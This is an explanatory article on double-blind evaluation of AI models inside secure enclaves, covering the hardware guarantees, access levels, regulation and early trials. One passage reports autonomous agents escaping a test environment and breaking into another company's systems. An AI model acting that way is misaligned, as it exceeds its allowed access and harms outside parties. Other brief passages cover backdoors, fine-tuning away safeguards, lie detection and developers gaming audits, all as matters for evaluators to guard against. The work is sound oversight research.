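# Auditing AI model weights inside secure enclaves

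## What an enclave audit is and what problem it answers

An enclave audit tests an AI model inside a sealed part of a computer, which keeps the tests hidden from the model's developer and the model hidden from the testers. This sealed part, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), is hardware that blocks the machine's operator from accessing its memory and lets a remote party check which program is running. The developer sends in the model over an encrypted connection, and the testers send in their questions. The enclave runs the model on the questions and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. Companies, government institutes and nonprofits have tried this a few times since 2024, most recently under the name "double-blind evaluation".

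Such an audit has three roles. The model owner is the developer who holds the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable code can run the model on an input to get an output, which is called inference. The evaluator is the regulator, government institute or independent auditor who brings the tests. The host is whoever physically possesses the machine and controls the software outside the enclave. The host is often a cloud company, but it can also be the model owner or the evaluator.

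### Two secrets and one test

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has a private set of prompts designed to draw harmful content out of a model in ways particular to Singapore. Google DeepMind does not publish the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. To test the model on these prompts, the institute could send them through Google's API, but Google's servers would then receive every prompt in plain text. Alternatively, Google could give the institute a copy of the weights, but Google would then have no technical means of controlling what happens to them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the trade-off that high-stakes outside testing has always required. The trade-off does not arise with open-weight models, which an evaluator can download.

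In practice, the evaluator nearly always has to expose its benchmark to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Their paper, *Double Blind Evals*, is the technical report on the Singapore trial and a companion trial. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) attribute this imbalance to bargaining power. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse it.

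Evaluators guard their tests for several reasons. The most familiar is benchmark contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data and its score reflects what it has already seen. This can happen by accident. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Double Blind Evals*, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Some developers also hold the questions outright. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, owns them and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set because they did not want their fully private questions to pass through a commercial API. The US standards agency NIST has also announced a programme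 that tests volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment.

Some tests are also dangerous to leak, because questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may themselves contain harmful information. A developer who never sees the questions can still gain from knowing the method. For example, if an evaluator will score a classifier only on the share of true cases it catches, the developer can raise that score by having it flag almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test and change their behaviour. An AI developer would not need such a detection method, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

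The model owner wants to keep the weights secret because they represent an enormous investment, competitors would like to have them, and a thief could put a dangerous model to use. The owner may also want to keep the architecture and inference code secret. But it also wants to see enough of the evaluator's work to be sure that the testing stays within the agreed bounds, which conflicts directly with keeping the tests secret.

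Isaac and colleagues maintain that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside prompts confidential. The case for enclaves does not depend on disproving this, because the problem is that evaluators have to take confidentiality on trust. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside evaluators get those terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them.

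There is a reasonable argument for letting developers see the tests. After the evaluator now known as METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to probe their own models. But they would rather give the evaluator more information about the model and keep the tests hidden from the owner, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the owner already knew. That seems right for tests whose value depends on surprise, but less obviously right for exploratory work, where the evaluator and owner look for problems together.

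An old solution for two parties who don't trust each other is to have a neutral third person see both their secrets and report only the result. Both parties then have to trust that person, who now knows more than either of them. An enclave is an attempt to replace that person with a machine.

### What the enclave guarantees

Someone who rents an ordinary virtual machine from a cloud company faces two risks. The company's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among many customers, can read the virtual machine's memory. The company could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Trask and colleagues call these the problems of privacy and veracity, and an enclave addresses both.

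To keep the enclave's data private, the chip generates a new encryption key when the enclave starts and encrypts everything the enclave writes to main memory. The hypervisor still manages that memory but can read only ciphertext. No software, including the host's, can read the key. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this protection as holding even if an attacker has compromised the underlying operating system.

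For veracity, the hardware measures the software as it loads by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip signs this fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed report called an attestation. A remote party compares the fingerprint in the report with that of the program they expected, and sends their data only if the two match.

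Neither guarantee is absolute. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the host can still see a program's pattern of memory use, and researchers have broken enclaves in several other ways. An enclave also doesn't guarantee that the program inside is trustworthy. In one of her examples, a user rents an Amazon enclave for a personal assistant program that gets its answers from Anthropic's Claude over the network. The enclave works correctly and hides the user's data from Amazon, but the program still sends the prompts to Anthropic, because Claude runs outside the enclave.

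Enclaves differ in how much they protect. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. Developers had to write software specially for it, and its small memory made machine learning difficult. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including the operating system, so ordinary software can run inside with little change. This is usually called a confidential virtual machine. Neither technology covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a large model's arithmetic, but recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, beginning with the H100, have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU proves its identity and firmware, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. An audit of a large model needs a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in this mode working together.

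### The two millionaires

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. He posed this as the smallest case of a general problem, in which several people each hold a private number and want to compute a function f of all the numbers without revealing them. For the millionaires, f(x₁, x₂) is 1 if x₁ < x₂ and 0 otherwise.

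Yao's solutions used only cryptography, so the two parties did not have to trust a shared machine. In the solution he described in full, Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, encrypts it with Alice's public key to get k, and sends her k − j + 1.
2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting from the one she received. The jth result is Bob's x, but she does not know j and all ten look equally random to her.
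3. She replaces each result by its remainder after division by a prime p, adds 1 to every entry after the ith, and sends Bob the list together with p.
4. Bob looks only at the jth entry. If it still equals the remainder of x, then i is at least j. If it is off by one, he is richer.

If Alice has 5 million and Bob has 8 million, Bob checks the eighth entry, finds the extra 1, and tells Alice that he has more. Neither learns anything else about the other's fortune.

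The messages in this version grow in proportion to the range of possible fortunes. In Yao's general construction, they grow with the size of the circuit that computes f, which is very large for a language model. Gloria Z reports broad agreement among researchers that enclaves are a more practical way to run private inference than computing on encrypted data.

Trask and colleagues solve the same puzzle with an enclave. One millionaire rents a machine and starts an enclave with a short open-source program, which takes in two balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, request its signed fingerprint from the chip and check that the fingerprint matches what they read. Each sends an encrypted balance into the enclave only after making this check. The program then outputs that Bob has more.

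Chip makers designed enclaves for a simpler situation, in which one customer running their own program wanted protection from one cloud company. The same hardware lets two millionaires who distrust each other do business, provided that both check the fingerprint and agree beforehand to what the program will do with their data. The millionaire who rented the machine is then shut out of it, as the cloud company is, and can only switch it off.

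In an audit, the weights replace one balance and the secret prompts replace the other. The program runs the model on the prompts and scores the answers. This setup has three difficulties, the first two of which also arise in Yao's puzzle.

Yao observed that no protocol can stop Alice from behaving as if she had a different fortune. Similarly, an enclave alone cannot stop a developer from loading a safer model than the one it sells. The result can also reveal private information. If Alice has 1 million, the lowest sum allowed, and learns that Bob is not richer, she knows that he also has 1 million. An audit that releases detailed results can likewise expose the model or the tests. Enclave audits add a third difficulty, which is that the developer's inference code and the evaluator's scoring method may themselves be secret, whereas the millionaires could read the whole program.

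### Where the idea came from

The proposal to audit AI this way grew out of a broader theory of information sharing. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) gave the name "structured transparency" to any arrangement that enforces rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. An old example is the secret ballot, which makes the count public without revealing how each person voted. Another is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can check a bag for explosives without showing what else is inside.

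They identified three obstacles. Whoever receives information can copy it and use it as they like. The information someone needs often comes bundled with information they should not have, as when a barman checking a customer's age also reads the address on the driving licence. And an overseer brought in to solve the first two problems could also misuse what they see. The remedy has five components, which apply fairly directly to an enclave audit.

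| Component | General meaning | In an enclave audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A party can process information without seeing it | The host runs the machine but can read neither weights nor prompts |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back to the inputs | The scores do not expose the weights or the prompts |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from | The evaluator can check which model went in |
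| Output verification | The recipient can check how the computation ran | Both sides can check that the agreed tests ran |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the agreed use will hold | Nothing runs until both sides approve it |

The 2020 paper lists enclaves only as one of about ten techniques for input privacy, but it already outlines the audit. An outside auditor could make sure that specific tests ran correctly while learning only their output. For example, auditors could examine a credit-scoring formula for fairness while the bank kept it secret.

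In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to outside scrutiny of frontier models. They added another obstacle, the edit problem, which is that someone who receives an audited model cannot tell whether anyone has changed it since the audit. Many private auditing schemes from these years protected only the owner. Bucknall and colleagues found that one required the owner to read and approve all the audit code, and that two others, which used cryptographic proofs, assumed the owner could see the whole audit.

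The enclave proposals introduced protection for both sides. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such exchanges, rehearsed the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using public stand-ins for confidential assets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) then proposed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other, with a public record of the results. In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The agreement covers tests where data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The trials on Gemini followed that summer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes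 them as the first in which two organisations used enclaves to protect assets that were actually confidential.

### A neutral venue?

The strongest claim for the method is that it does not matter who owns the machine. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the account of the 2024 rehearsal, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that nobody has to trust the cloud provider or the holder of the cloud account, so either party or an outsider could host the enclave. In their version, the parties must still trust whoever runs the service that checks the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues add that they must also trust the hardware maker.

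The Gemini trials show how easily one party can end up with several of those roles. Google owned the model and the cloud that hosted it, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI, the nonprofit evaluator in the companion trial, knew and accepted that some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and closed to inspection. *Double Blind Evals* discloses all this and includes a plan to revisit it. The 2020 paper had already raised the question of whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal for.

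The strongest version of the claim is that an evaluator could run its most sensitive tests on a machine in the developer's building, or a developer could load its weights onto a machine in the regulator's building, without either having to worry about whose building it was.

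## Deciding whether the audit needs the weights and whether it needs an enclave

An audit that only sends prompts and reads the replies does not need the weights, and if the prompts are public, it does not need an enclave either. So the evaluator should start with the question it wants to answer, work out how much access to the model's internals that question requires, and then decide what to hide from whom.

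### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes an evaluator's access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the freedom to retrain the model. The paper also uses "outside-the-box" for access to the developer's documents, training data and test results.

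Prompting can answer Singapore's question, whether a model will produce locally harmful content, because the question is about the model's replies. Prompting can also include privileges that the public doesn't get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts three of these as black-box access: a "helpful-only" version of the model that never learned to refuse, a view of its raw reasoning, and the ability to turn the safety filters on or off. The UK's AI Security Institute asked for the helpful-only version and control of the filters in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Without them, an evaluator who gets no answer to a question about a pathogen may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer.

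**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only replies would need to ask about 10,000 times to expect one such answer, but an evaluator who sees the probabilities can get the 0.0001 figure from a single run. The drawback for the developer is that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture.

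**Activations** are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's politics. With prompts alone, the evaluator can only collect examples in which the model didn't pander. With activations, the evaluator can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence than the examples that the model won't treat the two groups differently, though the classifier may just be a poor one.

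Developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, but in several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers almost entirely undid this training by fine-tuning the models on a small number of harmful examples. An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model will underestimate what a thief, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could get out of it.

An audit may well need to compute with the weights, but the evaluator rarely needs a copy of them. Casper and colleagues list techniques for examining a model, and only copying the parameters needs unrestricted access. The rest, including fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks, work through what they call "de facto white-box" access, where the evaluator's code runs on the model but the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

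### How much deeper access is worth

The main argument against black-box audits is that an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so its findings depend on which prompts it thought of. Such testing can find failures but can't prove there are none. It has a poor record with backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a hidden trigger, and it can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. Even some of the best attacks on closed models depended on white-box work, because researchers built them against open models and then transferred them to GPT-4 and Claude 2.

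Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access shows how the system behaves, works on any architecture and exposes less of the developer's property. Because this position only sets a minimum, it is compatible with the warning against stopping at black-box access. Neither position establishes how much an evaluator gains from each further level of access.

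Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how many of the audited model's layers each auditor could see, how many queries it got and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small benefit from seeing inside makes sense because that difference is a property of the classifier's outputs.

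The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by the chance that they rank a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the prediction did no better than guessing, scoring about 0.5 however many queries they made. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. With an enclave, the developer cannot swap answers if attestation shows that the program passes each prompt to the loaded model and returns the model's answer.

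The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer scored 0.90. So an evaluator looking for lies could ask for a single layer instead of the whole model.

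These gains were fragile. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, and more access made them worse at detecting some kinds. The first two tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so those effects may differ in size on frontier models. I conclude from this study only that the value of access depends heavily on the audit question, which is a reason to distrust any rule that requires the same access for every audit.

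### What regulators can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. Under the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a provider who refuses faces a fine. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

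The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force that same month, sets out the details. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and anything the provider's own employees can reach. This covers all four levels described above.

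Neither text mentions enclaves or attestation. "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include an enclave, but a provider could have trouble insisting on one, because the regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. An enclave that ran only pre-approved code might be such a constraint. The Commission can instead protect its tests by ordering the provider to switch off any logging that would record them, but it would still have to check whether the provider had obeyed.

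The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The code does specify at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside testers had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

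In the United States, pre-release access is formally voluntary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and then a framework for early government access. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Another firm, Pillsbury, writes that the access is subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections", wording that allows an enclave but doesn't require one. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using this section of the order to create mandatory licensing.

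The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework provides for enclaves. The UK's institute has no statutory power and tests by agreement with developers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

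### The alternatives

The easiest way to protect a test is to run it through the developer's ordinary interface under a no-logging contract. The weights never move and nobody has to build anything, but the test stays secret only if the developer honors the contract.

If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator's tests stay safe, but the developer has to rely on the evaluator's promises and security to protect the weights. Casper and colleagues think contracts can reduce this risk to a level that developers already accept from their own staff. They add that employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Even so, Trask and colleagues found that evaluators who get this level of access tend to have very close ties to the developer, such as being its employees.

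A third option is for evaluators to work under supervision at the developer's office. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, employing more than 300 inspectors who visit in person. On-site evaluators can investigate an unexpected result as soon as they see it, which is hard to do when both sides must approve the code beforehand. Supervision can also be remote. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research rate-limited, time-bounded access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) presents this arrangement as an example to follow.

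When an audit takes place at the developer's offices, the developer controls the building. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. An enclave would not have removed these limits, because they came from the terms of the investigation rather than the technology.

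Cryptography could in principle do without trust in people or chips, but the three main methods protect different things.

- A **zero-knowledge proof** lets the developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The developer computes the proof, so it normally sees the prompts.
- With **homomorphic encryption**, the evaluator encrypts its prompts and the developer runs the model on the encrypted text. Only the evaluator can decrypt the answers. By itself this doesn't prove that the developer used the right model.
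- **Multiparty computation** is the descendant of Yao's millionaires. The two sides run the model jointly on scrambled pieces of each other's data, and neither sees the whole.

All three alternatives to an enclave are slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own enclave approach, but give no figure. Their prototype had no GPU and produced about 1.8 tokens per second. If a proof system were a hundred times slower than that, it would take almost a minute per token, and 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about a month. There is less evidence about the other two methods, beyond the general view that enclaves are more practical for private inference. Charnock and colleagues expect that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient on large computations, and easier to operate, before anyone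 can rely on them at scale.

| Method | Are the weights safe from the evaluator? | Are the tests safe from the developer? | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging interface under contract | Yes | By promise only | Negotiation | In regular use |
| Handing over the weights | By promise only | Yes | Securing and running the model | Rare for frontier models |
| Supervised work on site | Largely | Only if the developer agrees not to watch | Staff time on both sides | In occasional use |
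| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Usually not | Very slow computation | Research |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Very slow computation | Research |
| Multiparty computation | Yes | Yes | Slow computation and heavy traffic | Research |
| Enclave | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, if the hardware holds | Legal work and code review | A few trials |

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing for an enclave with a suitable GPU at under 5%, and they regard human coordination as the bottleneck. That coordination adds to the cost of an already expensive audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for one that relies less on the company's word.

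### A rule for deciding

How deep the evaluator looks has surprisingly little to do with whether it needs an enclave. Singapore's test used nothing but prompts and had good reason to run in one. A study of activations on published prompts can do without one, provided that the developer offers a suitable interface. What matters is whether both sides have a secret and whether a promise is enough to protect it. An enclave adds something that a contract does not when four conditions hold:

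1. **The weights are closed.** With open weights, the evaluator can download the model and test it on its own machine.
2. **The tests must stay secret after the audit.** With public tests there is nothing to hide from the developer, and an ordinary interface will do. An enclave could still prove to outsiders which model earned the score, but that is a different purpose.
3. **A leak would be hard to notice or impossible to repair.** A contract works by threatening whoever breaks it, so it is weak against a breach that nobody detects. If the evaluator can cheaply write new questions, or plans to publish the old ones next month, a no-logging contract is enough.
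4. **The evaluator can write the tests in advance and work from limited results.** If experts need to improvise and look around inside the model, they will do better on site, even though the developer may see what they try.

The US government's classified hacking benchmark clearly meets the second and third conditions, and meets the first for any model with closed weights. Whether it meets the fourth depends on whether the tests run as a script or need an expert to run them interactively.

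## The enclave audits tried so far

Only the two evaluations of Gemini in 2026 combined closed weights with tests that had to stay secret. The other published trials used public models because they were meant to test whether an enclave audit works, how long it takes and what it costs.

| Trial | Model | Tests | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined with staff of Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset | Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 |
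| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 prompts for each of three public benchmarks | Amazon Nitro, no GPU |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Reading the model's activations | Eight NVIDIA H200s in confidential mode |
| AVERI and MLCommons, announced August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased MLCommons prompts | Google Cloud, Intel TDX with one H100 |
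| Singapore's AI Safety Institute, announced August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The institute's private prompts | Google Cloud, GPU enclave |

### A rehearsal with stand-ins

The 2024 pilot put no secrets at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead of one of its own models, and the UK institute supplied five rows of biology questions instead of its confidential tests. Trask and colleagues wanted to know whether two organizations could agree on a computation when each was hiding part of it from the other, and how much work the agreement would take.

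Each side set up a small cluster of servers running PySyft, OpenMined's program for controlling what outsiders may do with private data. Another copy of PySyft ran inside the enclave. Both sides had to open their firewalls so the three systems could reach one another.

1. Each side offered a mock version of its asset, with the same format as the real one but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks. She submitted it with rules on which assets the code could use, under what conditions it could run and who would receive the output.
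3. Both sides read the code and the rules, and could check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. Each then signed its approval. A shared log let them review every action taken in the project.
4. PySyft sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The mocks are needed because a program that tests a language model has to fit that model's interface, and its author needs something to try it on. The millionaires didn't need mocks because a bank balance is just a number.

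The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The enclave took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to receive the assets, run the job and deliver the result. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing the computation and agreeing to it.

Those 27 minutes don't include the time each organization needed to get internal permission to take part. Trask and colleagues had planned to assess that burden too, but published no figure for it. They also published no score, though this matters little because the audit only tested GPT-2 on five questions.

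The pilot left some problems open. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit. Larger models need many GPUs, and the timing of the messages between them could leak information about the model. The participants also found the security checks too technical. They asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

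OpenMined had come across this last problem before. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of earlier work on the software, draws on interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. The designer found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked, because people couldn't interpret its guarantees or tell how it would enforce their rules. In response, the designer prototyped screens where each organization could vote on a proposed computation and non-technical staff could follow its progress.

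### The price of an enclave without a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured how an enclave affects price, speed and scores. They chose Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU and limited memory, so that their protocol would also work on better hardware. To fit Llama 3.1 8B into a Nitro enclave, they used a version compressed by quantization, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16.

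The team ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In XSum, the model writes short summaries of news articles, which the team scored by their similarity to reference summaries. ToxicChat contains real user messages, including some attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the team used a separate classifier to count the toxic replies. For comparison, the team also ran the same compressed model outside an enclave on four and eight processor cores, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

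| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

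In Schnabl and colleagues' table, the enclave prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference ($5.80 ÷ $0.12), but their introduction and conclusion say 21.7 times. The 21.7 is the ratio for four ordinary cores without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as those cores, and the mistake probably came from quoting the two ratios side by side instead of multiplying them.

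Very little of that 48-fold cost comes from the enclave's protection. On four cores, the model ran only about 10% slower inside the enclave than outside. The price doubled because the enclave takes its cores from a larger machine and the customer pays for the whole machine. The rest of the cost comes from running the model without a GPU.

A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so 500 of them would cost only about a dollar in the enclave. They would take almost three hours, compared with a minute and a half on the GPU. For a model of this size, the wait matters more than the cost. A frontier model wouldn't fit in the enclave at all.

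The enclave had no clear effect on the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone easily moves an accuracy near 50% by two points, and the enclave's 51.4% lies between the two results from ordinary processors. The GPU's better scores reflect the uncompressed model and different settings. Compression is still a problem for an auditor, because if the enclave has room only for a compressed model, the audit tests a slightly different model from the one customers use.

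The prototype used a public model and public benchmarks, so it tested the protocol's engineering but not whether two wary organizations would accept it.

### Looking inside a much larger model

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU enclave could cut the overhead to about fivefold. *Double Blind Evals* cites a much lower figure of under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from the trials.

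*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) provides more recent measurements. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, so they have an interest in good results. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used Tinfoil's service to run GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. It also attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. This is the only trial described here in which anyone examined the model's internals.

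In ordinary use, GPU confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%. With vllm-lens attached, it slowed the model by 33.4%. The difference comes from how the processor and GPU work together:

- To generate one token, the GPU carries out hundreds of operations, and the processor has to start each one.
- Inference software normally avoids most of this traffic by recording the whole sequence once. The processor can then replay it with a single instruction per token.
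- The small pieces of Python that copy out the activations don't run during a replay, so vllm-lens has to turn the recording off.
- Every operation then needs its own exchange between processor and GPU. In confidential mode these exchanges are encrypted, and the small delay on each one adds up.

McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this explanation by turning off the recording without attaching vllm-lens. Confidential mode then slowed the run by 33.1%, compared with 38.3% in the same test with the full tool, so the tool's own code accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the slowdown.

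These percentages compare the same setup with and without confidential mode, so they leave out the larger slowdown from using vllm-lens at all. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a normal run took 0.445 seconds, while a run with vllm-lens took 1.567 seconds outside confidential mode and 2.168 seconds inside it. An evaluator who wants activations from an enclave therefore waits nearly five times as long as a customer who just wants an answer, but most of that delay would occur on an ordinary machine too. A better tool could reduce the delay by turning off the recording only for the layers under study.

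The trial shows that a very large model can run in confidential mode while an evaluator reads its activations. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so its developer had nothing to protect, and the trial doesn't show that a developer would allow this access. Pour Demain's white paper also proposes letting the evaluator steer the model's internal representations, see which specialized parts of the network handle an input, and compute how the output responds to small changes in the input.

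*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a similar design. A standard interface would give evaluators useful signals from inside the model without the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much they could take away. A developer would have to trust that exit, because activations can reveal a good deal about a model even if the weights never leave.

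### Gemini and the first real secrets

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate and keeps some of its prompts in reserve. These reserve prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had processed them, and the people who supplied them had signed strict non-disclosure terms. AVERI used some of them to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's institute then tested the same model with its own prompts.

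MLCommons had already used its MedPerf platform to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that hosted the Gemini trials.

*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, describes a procedure much like the one from 2024. The main addition is that each side can black out secret parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list.

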